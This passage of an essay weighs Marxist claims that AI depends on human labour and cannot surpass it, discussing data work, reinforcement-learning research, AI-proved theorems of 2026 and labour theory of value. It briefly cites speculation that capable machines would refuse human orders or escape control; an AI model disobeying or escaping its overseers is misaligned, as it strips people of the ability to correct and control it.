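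A defender could reply that the labs have avoided collapse only by filtering their data and hiring people like Katya. This may well be part of the explanation. It implies only that models would get worse if all the human data disappeared, which is a reasonable hypothesis but a much weaker claim than the lecture's.

Even this hypothesis doesn't show that AI needs living labour, because the human text that protects a model from collapse can be old. An encyclopedia from 2021 stays uncontaminated however much AI text later appears on the web, and developers can reuse it in every round of training. In Marx's terms, it is dead labour. The research on collapse therefore shows that models benefit from past human work, but Pasquinelli's conclusion holds only if they need new work continually.

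Nor does the "real data" in these studies have to come from people. For a network that forecasts rain, it comes from the weather.

### Once, now or always

A system may have needed human work in the past, need it now, or need it unavoidably. A language model certainly needed it in the past, because it could not have learned English without English speakers. But this does not show that it still needs human work or always will, just as most adults can feed themselves although they once needed someone to feed them.

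AI labs also need human labour now, as Mercor's revenue shows, but that need may depend on prices. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (Deranty and Corbin, 2022) discusses what other scholars call "humanly extended automation", in which people do some of the jobs around an automated process, for example in a warehouse. People may keep such jobs even when a machine could do them, because they do them better or more cheaply. A lab may likewise hire a lawyer to write grading criteria only while the lawyer's are better than a model's.

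It is harder to show that the need is unavoidable. The best argument is that people change. Nobody can work out from a 2021 encyclopedia what teenagers will find funny in 2030, or how a company will want its invoices laid out. Foody similarly says that a business agent has to know both how people do a task and how a particular firm wants it done. Just as a weather forecaster always needs new observations, a system that serves people will always need to find out what they want.

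This need is permanent, but it is a need for information, which people can provide without working for anyone. A system could learn new slang by reading messages and learn a firm's habits by watching its staff. Casilli would say that these people are working without recognition or pay, and there is a good case for compensating them. But if everything people do counts as labour whenever a machine learns from it, the claim that AI depends on labour means only that a system, like an anthropologist, has to observe people to know about them.

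The need also applies only to knowledge of people. A system that designs batteries can learn from experiments, and one that writes code can learn from whether the code runs. People's changing habits don't limit this kind of learning, though other things may limit how far it can take a system beyond its human teachers.

### Employers depend on workers too

Even if AI will always need human work, the conclusion doesn't follow, because something can depend on people and still have power over them. Marx's criticism of capital rests on this. He compared capital to a vampire, dead labour that lives only by sucking living labour, and he argued that capital harms and controls workers even though the factory would stop without them.

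Workers have power over an employer if they can withhold their work together and the employer can't easily replace them. The labs depend on data workers as a group, but not on any individual worker. 凤凰网's account of one of them, Katya, illustrates how little of this power data workers have. Before starting, she had to sign a contract and install monitoring software on her computer. Mercor's managers referred to the company she was working for only as "the client". When her first project ended, she had no income and nobody to bargain with, and she accepted the next offer although it came on a Sunday evening and gave her 45 minutes to sign the contract and join a briefing.

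Dependence still gives people some protection while it lasts. A system that needed thousands of technicians to keep its data centres running would damage itself if it harmed them all, and the technicians could shut it down if they acted together and in time. How much of the upkeep people still do therefore matters, but the protection works only if they know what they are maintaining and are willing to stop.

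A superintelligent agent that needed human work could also pay for it. Mercor already uses an AI interviewer to assess applicants. Katya never found out whose model she was training, and her working day would have been much the same if the client had been an AI agent able to pay her.

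## Whether a system trained on human work can surpass it

A machine that no longer depended on people might still be no better than they are. In *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence*, Pasquinelli denies that AI is a form of superintelligence and calls it a mechanisation of "the average intelligence of a given society". He writes that systems such as ChatGPT produce their output from the average values of huge digital archives, which makes them a model of the average human being with the extremes removed.

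This could mean any of three things:

- A model's outputs are averages of what people have produced.
- A model can't do better than the best person whose work it learned from.
- A model can't go beyond the combined knowledge of its society.

A ceiling at the level of the best person would support the exclusion claim most strongly, because a superintelligence by definition greatly exceeds the best human performance.

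### Whether models output averages

Sentences, unlike heights, have no average. If half of all writers spell a word "colour" and the other half "color", a language model gives each spelling a probability of about 50 per cent and then writes one or the other rather than a mixture. The training loss for next-token prediction is also very high when a model gives the correct token almost no probability, so a model that treated every unusual word as nearly impossible would perform very badly.

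A model's prediction also depends on the preceding text. Suppose that 10 per cent of the texts on some medical question come from specialists, who give the right answer, and the rest repeat a popular mistake. A model that sees only the question should give the right answer a probability of 10 per cent. Now suppose the text opens with a phrase that 40 per cent of the specialists use but only 2 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 texts, 58 open with the phrase, 40 of them by specialists. The model should now give the right answer a probability of 40 in 58, or about 69 per cent, even though most of the texts on the question get it wrong.

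Pasquinelli has a better case if he means that models tend to sound alike. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares a small language model with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. In sixteen answers to the same competition problem, the original model used an average of 15.6 different openings, while the trained model used only 3.2 and usually started with "Alright, I have this problem". But the training also raised the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt from 10 to 19.3 per cent. A model can become more uniform and more capable at the same time, perhaps because much of the variety it loses consists of mistakes.

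### Why an average need not be a ceiling

Suppose three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases (0.7³) and exactly two are right in 44.1 per cent (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five such judges, the figure is 83.7 per cent.

The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook and always go wrong together, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. Voting can also make accuracy worse. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time.

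In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in chess. They trained small language models to predict the next character in the written record of a game, using data from about a billion games on the website Lichess. They did not tell the models the rules or show them a board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

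The 1000 and 1300 models both reached ratings of around 1500. The 1000 model's rating was about 1450, so under the usual formula it should score about 93 per cent against a player rated 1000.

The models did this well only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks a move other than the one it rates likeliest. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts the people in its data would. Near zero, it almost always plays the likeliest move, which is like taking a vote among those people. Suppose ten players face the same position, four find the good move and the other six make six different blunders. A model at temperature 1 plays the good move 40 per cent of the time, but near zero it plays it nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model that simply reproduces the mixture of its experts, as it does at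 temperature 1, can't beat the best of them.

The 1500 model did not exceed a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its players' mistakes were too similar to cancel out, and they found that players in that group did vary less in their moves in common positions. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who often slips up, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way.

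Zhang and colleagues also warn that their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A rating of 1500 is far below a master's, and a vote can only choose a move that some voters already play. The experiment disproves the general rule that a model can't beat its best teacher, without showing how a model could beat everybody.

Pasquinelli should not find this strange. In Marx's account of the workshop, the collective worker has more strength, skill and attention than any one member. In the same essay, Pasquinelli writes that what "truly makes AI superhuman" is that it embodies culture as a collective actor, which he identifies with the collective worker. Because schools have made exams so formal, he also expects AI to excel in any educational test, which an average pupil does not do.

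### Predicting a text and writing it

In *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, points out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, somebody can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" by picking the two prime numbers and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to work out the factors, which becomes extremely hard when the numbers are long.

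Scientific papers are a less artificial example. A chemist who writes up an experiment only has to copy down the result, but a model needs some knowledge of chemistry to predict that result before reading it. The text is human work, but its content depends partly on how the natural world behaves.

Several readers objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. One pointed out that we can't infer from a task's difficulty how well a particular system will learn it, since a model with limited computing power may just keep incurring a penalty on the long numbers. Another saw no reason to believe that existing kinds of network could ever get so good at prediction. A third thought that long outputs would degrade, because each word a model writes takes it a little further from the human text it learned from.

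The worry about long outputs is much less convincing now that models work through tasks that take a skilled person a day. The other two objections are fair, but Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering people who thought that training on human text must stop at human intelligence. His argument succeeds against that view, because training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model has matched the writer. It doesn't show how much better the model will get.

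### Learning without human examples

Board games show most clearly that a system can learn without human teachers. In 2017, Google's AI lab DeepMind gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but no human games. AlphaZero started by playing against itself more or less at random. To help choose each move, it searched through possible continuations. Training on these games then adjusted its neural network to predict the moves that the search rated highest and the eventual winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better games for further training.

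In a 1,000-game chess match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against the Stockfish program, lost 6 and drew the rest. People had supplied the rules, software and chips, but no example games. Within chess, AlphaZero surpassed the best human player, and its play reflected knowledge of the game that all human players together lacked.

A defender of Pasquinelli can say that chess is a special case because its rules determine who has won and a computer can play millions of games at little cost. Most work has no such clear test of success. Mathematics and programming come closest, because a program can check an answer or run code, and developers have relied most on reinforcement learning in these fields.

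### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat its successful attempts, so a model that fails every attempt at a problem has nothing to learn from.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning brings out abilities that the base model (the model before this training) already has. They let each model try a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with dozens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

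A toy example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model has a 20 per cent chance of solving an easy problem and a 2 per cent chance of solving a hard one, and training changes these to 90 per cent and zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 11 to 45 per cent. But the base model will almost certainly solve both problems within 1,024 attempts at each, whereas the trained model will never solve the hard one.

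Yue and colleagues contrasted this with reinforcement learning in games such as Go, where programs do discover new strategies. They also found that a small model could solve a wider range of problems after learning from a stronger model's worked answers. If they are right, a language model's abilities come mainly from the text it was first trained on, which is consistent with the labour theory.

One reply was that a model with a thousand attempts will sometimes guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this standard, a trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had read the reasoning on a few dozen hard problems and found that the base model usually produced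 correct reasoning at least once.

Much of the newest evidence supports Yue and colleagues, at least for the fairly small models that outside researchers can study. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared twenty published models with the earlier models they were trained from. Most of the improvement came from finishing an answer within the length limit, or from being right more often on problems that the earlier model could sometimes solve. Problems that only the trained model solved, minus those that only the earlier model solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only about five of these successes (3.5 per cent) held up.

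The experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had the base model write the answers, but replaced its next token with the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This changed about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent. That word is unlikely to supply much mathematical knowledge, so the base model must have been able to do more than it usually did.

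*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on mathematics often reduced the share of mathematics problems that a model could solve in 1,024 attempts. But the same training raised that share from 34 to 51 per cent on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved. In 12.7 per cent of its answers, the trained model used a method that appeared in none of the base model's sixteen answers to the same question. Training may not have invented these methods, because a method that the base model uses 2 per cent of the time has a 72 per cent chance of not appearing in sixteen answers.

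In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides by separating the skills a problem needs from the ability to combine them. Qu describes a 2025 experiment in which Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model to apply two functions, f and g, but never showed it f(g(x)), which applies f to the result of g. The model learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning and could do so in new settings. But in Qu's own tests on three small models, even a model that had mastered every part could fail to improve if none of its attempts at the whole problem succeeded. A modest number of examples of the combination was enough for it to start improving.

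*Select and Improve* (2026) found much the same. Reinforcement learning extended a model's skill to problems with three to five parts after the model had seen two-part problems, but a model that had not seen those examples did not improve at all. This suggests that developers should start with problems a model can sometimes solve and make them harder as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model could do.

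Bringing out an ability and adding one differ less than the dispute suggests. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so in a sense every proof is already "in" the base model. Yue and colleagues admit that even random typing would eventually produce the right reasoning, which is why they stop at a realistic number of attempts. But if a proof needs twenty steps and a model gets each one right half the time, its chance of completing the proof is about one in a million. If practice on shorter problems makes it right 90 per cent of the time at each step, the chance rises to 12 per cent. The model can now prove something that was out of its reach, although it has learned no new kind of step.

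Both sides also compare a model with its own base model rather than with people. Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right that the base model sets a ceiling, that ceiling could be above the level of the best mathematician. If a program can check the answers, one success in a thousand attempts may be enough to solve a problem nobody has solved.

### The mathematics of 2026

Unsolved problems directly test whether a system trained on human work can surpass it, because no model can have learned a solution that nobody had written down. AI solved several famous open problems in the second half of 2026.

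The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer has checked it.

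In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid with twenty rows, each quantity has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids calculating every term, so the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a power of the grid's size. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow called this the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

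One of Anthropic's internal models resolved the invariant subspace problem on 2 December by finding a counterexample. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space similarly maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. A Hilbert space can have infinitely many dimensions. The paper explaining the counterexample is five pages long. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

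These results show that, at least in mathematics, a model can do better than the best person it learned from. Excellent mathematicians had worked on all three problems for decades, but none of them had a proof, so a vote among them would not have solved the problems.

### The dispute over credit

The labour theory suggests the reply that the machines were using unacknowledged work. In the case of Navier–Stokes, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. The two had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, for part of that work. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that they think their work may have influenced the AI's output without attribution.

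Mills (2026) reported on the day of the announcement, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, that OpenAI denies any ties to other research. The company says it did not see the work and that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex over the previous two months could not have influenced the model that found the proof. Washenko (2026), in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, calls the question of credit "murky", which still seems right.

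The dispute matters a lot for who deserves the credit, but much less for whether AI can surpass the people it learns from. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI owes two people credit for an idea that may have saved its agents a great deal of searching, since even hearing that a method looks promising can save months. But the agents would still have turned the method into a finished proof before anybody had published one. If OpenAI is right, the agents still relied on generations of published mathematics, as any human mathematician would have. The dispute has no bearing on the other two theorems.

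Buckmaster and Alpöge's research shows how hard it has become to separate human contributions from those of AI. On 20 November they released a proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. They too had relied heavily on AI, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity…* (2026).

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter three days after OpenAI's announcement. Voss reports that they criticised AI labs for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of understanding between researchers. Computers can do much of the verification, but checking a proof does not pass on an understanding of it. If a machine produces a proof that no one has followed, people can use the theorem without anyone knowing why it is true. Such a proof adds to the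 general intellect as the "Fragment on Machines" describes it, but not as Virno does, because he located it in living people.

### Longer tasks and old ideas

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress on a wider range of cognitive work than mathematics, though most of its tasks involve software. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. It calls this length the model's time horizon. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person eight hours, however long the model itself takes.

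In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, which is hard to reconcile with average intelligence. But a model that fails half the time is not yet a reliable worker, and the 27-hour figure comes only from tasks whose answers can be checked.

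The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

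Epoch AI's finding is the best recent evidence for something like Pasquinelli's view, though it comes from a single employer's tasks. Many human researchers also reuse ideas and stop at their first attempt, but a superintelligence would have to do far better than the best of them in nearly all cognitive work. No public model is close to that. The models that proved the theorems may be better, but they had the advantage of working on problems where a proof is either valid or invalid.

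Differences in how easily answers can be checked probably explain much of the gap between the theorems and the research reports. A proof checker can reward an argument that no person would have thought of. When people rate answers, training can reward only what the raters recognise as good, so a brilliant report may score no higher than a plausible one. This could hold models near the level of their raters in some fields for years. But the limit comes from the lack of a good test, and would also apply to a system that had never seen any human work. It doesn't apply where experiments or later events show whether an answer was right.

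### Beyond what society knows

It is harder to say whether a model can exceed the combined knowledge of its society. If that knowledge means everything somebody has already established, the 2026 proofs exceeded it, since nobody had established those theorems. If it also includes everything that follows from the axioms and methods people already had, the proofs did not exceed it, but no human mathematician ever has either. The second definition does set a real limit, but one so high that it isn't specific to machines.

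Outside mathematics, how far a system can surpass human work depends on what it can learn from. A model that has only existing texts can't learn the result of an experiment nobody has done, unless the result follows from what those texts contain. A model that can run experiments can also learn results that don't follow from the texts.

An AI could still be superintelligent even if it never added anything to what society knows. No doctor has read more than a tiny part of the medical literature, and hardly any doctor also knows materials science, contract law and Mandarin. A system that had all this knowledge, and could apply whatever part of it a problem needed, would greatly exceed the best person at most cognitive work. Pasquinelli's description of AI as a mechanised general intellect is compatible with such a system.

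## Value, labour power and machines that could do any job

In Marx's terms, a system that did every job better than the best person would still create no value. He held that machines only pass on value they already have, and that all new value comes from living labour. This labour theory of value is about what products are worth, so it is separate from the labour theory of automation, which is about where the designs of machines come from. But the theory of value has led some Marxists to argue that automation has limits. Ernest Mandel, for instance, thought full automation was impossible under capitalism because it would abolish profit.

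### What a machine passes on

Marx divides a firm's spending into constant capital, which pays for machines, buildings and materials, and variable capital, which pays wages. Suppose a bakery spends 80 on flour, fuel and wear to its ovens, and 20 on wages. The 80 passes unchanged into the value of the bread. The bakers' work adds 40 of new value, of which 20 covers their wages and 20 is surplus value for the owner. The bread is worth 120, so the owner makes 20 on an outlay of 100, a profit rate of 20 per cent.

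Gil Schaeffer's letter to the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut, *Comment on “Why Machines Don’t Create Value”* (2021), quotes a passage of *Capital* in which Marx says that a machine costing £150 can never add more than £150 to the value of its products, however useful it is. Labour power can add more value than it costs, because workers can work for longer than it takes to cover their wages.

Now suppose the bakery buys better ovens and employs half as many bakers. It spends 90 on constant capital and 10 on wages, and the bakers add 20, which leaves a surplus of 10. The profit rate falls to 10 per cent. If c is constant capital, v is wages and s is surplus value, the rate is s/(c + v). As long as the surplus equals the wages, the rate falls whenever c grows relative to v. Marx expected mechanisation to push profit rates down across the economy in this way.

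Other changes can cancel the fall in the profit rate. If food and clothes become cheaper, the remaining bakers may be able to live on 5, which raises the surplus to 15. If flour and ovens also become cheaper and constant capital drops from 90 to 70, the profit rate is 15/75, or 20 per cent again. But if no bakers remain, there is no new value to divide between wages and surplus.

The owner of a single bakery sees none of this. The first owner to install better ovens can bake more cheaply than everyone else and still sell at the going price. As Oxford University Press (2017) explains on its blog, machines really are a source of extra surplus value for the capitalist, who therefore concludes that they are a source of value. The extra profit disappears once the other bakeries have the same ovens.

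### Profits without workers

The American philosopher George Caffentzis defends Marx's claim in *Why Machines Cannot Create Value*, an essay in *In letters of blood and fire* (2013; Spanish edition, *En letras de sangre y fuego*, 2020). He starts with an obvious difficulty that Marx had also noticed. Some highly automated companies make a lot of money, and a capitalist with no workers could apparently earn an average profit.

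Marx's solution was that goods don't usually sell at their values. Suppose an economy consists of the original bakery and an automated mill that spends 100 on machines and materials and nothing on wages. Together the two firms spend 200 and make a surplus of 20, all of it from the bakers' labour. If the mill made no profit, its owner would move into baking and flour would become scarce. The price of flour rises until both firms earn the same 10 per cent profit and each sells its output for 110. The bakery gets 110 for bread worth 120, and the mill gets 110 for flour worth 100. Caffentzis's example is an oil platform, which may have only twenty or thirty workers but collects value from people working all over the economy.

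This means the claim that "machines create no value" can't be tested by looking at one company's accounts. The claim also gives no reason to expect a company run entirely by AI to fail. On Marx's account, such a company could do very well while other firms still employed people.

Caffentzis extends the argument to perpetual-motion machines. Nineteenth-century physicists joked that such a machine would make money out of nothing. Marx wrote in 1858 that it would be the ideal machine, but it would cost nothing to replace and so would pass on no value. Caffentzis compares its inventor to an alchemist who makes gold cheap by learning to make it. Software comes close to being such a machine. Training a large model takes a lot of labour, but copying it takes almost none, so each copy adds almost no value, even if it can do everything the original can.

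### Caffentzis on thinking machines

The harder objection is that a machine might do exactly what a worker does. Caffentzis takes this seriously because of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Turing described a simple device that follows a fixed table of rules as it moves along a tape, reading, writing and erasing symbols one square at a time. He argued that such a device can do any calculation a person can do by following rules. He also proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other when given its description.

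Caffentzis concludes that a machine can do any work that is standard and repeatable, mental or manual. So if labour created value because of what it accomplishes, a machine that accomplished the same would create value too. He treats this as absurd for a Marxist and looks for the source of value in something workers can refuse to do. In the interview that opens the Spanish edition, he says that the value of labour comes from workers' capacity to say "no", since capital has to take account of labour because labour isn't automatic.

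This defence makes a large concession, since it puts no limit on the work machines could do. It is also somewhat circular. Caffentzis assumes that machines create no value and then looks for a difference between machines and people that would explain why. Someone who doubted the assumption would conclude that machines can create value. The power to strike also explains why employers have to bargain with workers better than it explains why labour time should determine what bread is worth.

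The defence also has an odd consequence for superintelligence. If labour is a source of value because workers can refuse to do it, then a machine that disobeys people, like those Bostrom worries about, might also be a source of value, even though an obedient machine would not be.

Caffentzis thinks Marx had political reasons for choosing a theory in which machines don't create value. The writer Andrew Ure had boasted that employers could defeat strikes by ordering machines, such as the automatic spinning machine an engineer built for Lancashire mill owners. If machines created value, capital could eventually do without workers. Marx's theory implies that employers who mechanise in response to strikes risk lowering the profit rate. Caffentzis points out that Marx could have argued that machines do create value, but that this value belongs to society because general scientific and social labour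 produced it. He credits Thorstein Veblen with this view, which would suit Pasquinelli's account of AI.

### Wright's robot taxi

Ian Wright, a Marxist writer on economics, turns the objection into a thought experiment in *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021). It has four steps:

1. A taxi driver works for a large company, which makes a profit from the rides.
2. The company hides the driver in a box. Customers can still say where they want to go and pay by card.
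3. One day it replaces the driver with a robot that drives and responds in exactly the same way. The robot costs as much to build and maintain as the driver's wages.
4. Customers notice nothing, and the company's profit stays the same.

According to Marx's theory, the driver was the source of the profit, but the profit remains without a driver. Wright calls this a Turing test for the theory, after Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether people can tell its answers from a person's. He then considers the usual Marxist replies and rejects them all.

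| Marxist reply | Wright's objection |
|---|---|
| Value is a social relation between people. | This repeats the theory. One could also measure costs in oil or corn. |
| Every society has to allocate its labour. | It has to allocate land and machines too. |
| Every industry uses human labour. | Every industry combines it with other things. |
| People maintain and reproduce themselves. | So do animals, and a robot could order its own spare parts. |
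| People work towards goals. | So do animals and some robots, and only behaviour affects profit. |
| Workers struggle for a bigger share. | So do capitalists, often with more success. |
| Workers can refuse to work. | Machines also stop, and some shut themselves down to prevent damage. |
| People control production. | In many factories the machinery sets the pace. |
| People made the machines. | They used earlier machines to do it. |

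Wright himself replies that the experiment stops too soon. He reads Marx's theory as an explanation of why profits change, not of their level at one moment. Suppose Uber has switched to robots and Lyft has kept its drivers. People then start ordering more restaurant food for delivery. The robots don't detect the change, or can't identify it as a way to make money, but Lyft's drivers realise that they can deliver meals between rides, so Lyft's profits rise and Uber's don't.

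According to Wright, people have "universal causal powers", meaning that they can find ways to work harder or smarter in any job. He says machines have only particular powers and become obsolete when circumstances change. An item of constant capital picked at random, in his example, will probably be something like a brick or a chair, which cannot find a better way to do its job.

The randomly chosen brick is a poor test, because one machine with universal powers would be enough to refute the general claim. Wright claims only that no machine matches people's powers "as of today", and he sees no technical reason why one never could. He expects an intermediate stage of "hybrid capital", machines that can produce surplus value for a while before their limitations show. He thinks people will eventually build machines that can learn, adapt and repair themselves, and that these equals "would in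 all likelihood not take orders from us". He even hopes that they will surpass us and gently retire us.

Wright begins by defending Marx's claim that machines create no value and ends with something close to Bostrom's superintelligence. He is probably right to separate what machines can do now from what they could do later. But he doesn't explain why machines that equal us would disobey. Being able to spot a market for food deliveries doesn't by itself make a machine want independence, and a machine could also escape control while being worse than people at most jobs.

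### The contrast in 2026

Wright's contrast fits most machines of 2021 well, but not the general-purpose agents of 2026. The same model can write software, translate a contract and search for a proof, and nobody built it for just one of these jobs. METR's optimisation tasks, on which models already rival skilled people, come close to Wright's idea of working smarter, because they aim for a better result from the same resources. An agent given Uber's sales figures and customer messages, and told to look for new business, could certainly suggest delivering food.

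Machines still differ from human workers. Epoch AI found a reliance on old ideas, which is roughly what Wright would expect of machines. Most agents also need somebody to give them a goal. But so did many of the workers in Wright's article, and he admits they seldom get a chance to innovate. A company could give an agent the standing goal of raising profits, the same goal Wright's drivers were pursuing.

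Wright's criterion implies that some machines have probably begun to create value. "Hybrid capital" is a reasonable name for them, since they can improve how some work is done but not yet all of it. A Marxist who rejects this conclusion has to reject the criterion, as Wright's critics in Cosmonaut did.

### The replies in Cosmonaut

Schaeffer objects that Wright's theory isn't Marx's and that Marx's is wrong anyway. He accuses Marx of keeping "two sets of accounting books" by counting only what a machine cost to make but everything a worker adds. Schaeffer says that under the machine's rule, workers would also pass on only the cost of keeping them alive, and that under the worker's rule, machines would create a surplus, because no capitalist buys a machine that doesn't add more than it costs.

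Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, responds to both Schaeffer and Wright. He agrees with Schaeffer that Marx never based value on people's special creative powers. If Marx had, Ross argues, his theory would become more outdated with every advance in AI, and Wright would have to say whether ChatGPT creates value. Ross also accuses Wright of confusing profit with productivity. His example is Einstein, who worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. Relativity transformed industry, but on Ross's reading of Marx, only Einstein's work at the patent office contributed to profits.

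Ross argues that machines create no value because capitalists buy and sell them like any other commodity. Suppose a robot costs 1,000 and makes goods that sell for 1,200. Other firms will build the same robot, and the price of the goods will fall to 1,000. Workers are different because they own nothing but their labour power and have to sell it on unequal terms. Capitalists therefore keep whatever the workers produce beyond their wages.

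This is a better answer to Schaeffer than Wright's, but it has a gap. Competition between bakeries should also push the price of bread down towards the cost of flour and wages. Ross says this doesn't happen because the capitalist class monopolises the means of production. But a class that monopolised the mines, power stations and chip factories might also keep the price of robot-made goods above their cost. Ross replies that a monopolist with a special robot only takes profit from other capitalists. That follows if labour fixes total profit, which is what Schaeffer was disputing.

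Ross also imagines a robot that can reproduce itself. It works ten hours a day, four on its own upkeep and reproduction and six on making a gadget. He says this would be slavery rather than capitalism. Under perfect competition the gadget would cost nothing, so the owner would have plenty of gadgets but no profit. He concludes that a fully automated economy would have a profit rate of zero and that capitalism would break down.

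Unlike Mandel, Ross doesn't think this will stop automation, because each firm gains by replacing workers before its rivals do, even if all firms lose when everybody does it. Ross strictly defends Marx's value theory but still regards full automation as a real prospect, and expects automation to spread until capitalism collapses.

### Horses, people and universal robots

In *Humans, Robots and Values*, the computer scientists Renaud and Cockshott (2016) think Marx's distinction between labour and labour power came from James Watt, who measured what horses could do in order to sell steam engines. Watt distinguished a horse's power, its ability to work, from the work it did.

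Steam engines replaced horses quickly because a horse can do little except pull. People can do almost any job, and Renaud and Cockshott call us "universal robots". They reject Marx's view that only people plan before they act, since some spiders seem to work out a route before they set off. They think people are different because we combine hands, language and the ability to understand what others are thinking.

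In 2016 they had good reason to think machines were far from this. Their university had a robot that folded clothes, but it weighed a ton, and the seventh floor of the building had to be reinforced to hold it. They concluded that robots would not seriously threaten to replace people in the labour market until someone built a universal one. Today's agents can use language and often work out what a person wants, but most lack hands for physical work.

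Renaud and Cockshott also support the labour theory of value with statistics. They report that, across the industries of almost any country, the correlation between the labour needed for an industry's output and the price of that output is above 0.95. They say labour therefore explains 95 per cent of the variation in prices, but a correlation of 0.95 means it explains only about 90 per cent (0.95²). Part of the correlation may reflect industry size, because a bigger industry both employs more people and sells more. Their stronger evidence is that labour predicts prices much better than oil, steel or energy does.

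Oil, however, can have a surplus in the same formal sense as labour, for example if producing a barrel uses up a third of a barrel. Labour's special place therefore depends on how well it explains prices. Renaud and Cockshott suggest that labour may explain prices because people are the only resource that every industry needs. If universal robots took over that role, labour would stop regulating prices.

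Renaud and Cockshott use a model by the mathematician John von Neumann to show that capitalism could continue without workers. In von Neumann's model, workers are another product, made from food, clothes and so on. Renaud and Cockshott replace them with robots. In a very simple version, 100 robots spend a year making new ones, and at the end there are 110, not counting those that wore out. A firm that started with 100 robots has made a 10 per cent profit. Competition can't remove this profit by making robots cheaper, because robots are both the firm's input and its output.

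Such an economy contains no value in Marx's sense, because it contains no human labour. It still has firms, prices, profits and growth, and it could expand until it reached the physical limits of the Earth. If the owners took the surplus as luxuries, the economy would stop growing but could carry on indefinitely. Ross's breakdown happens only if we measure profit in hours of human labour. Renaud and Cockshott worry more about what would happen to the workers, whom the owners would no longer need.

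### Could an AI have labour power?

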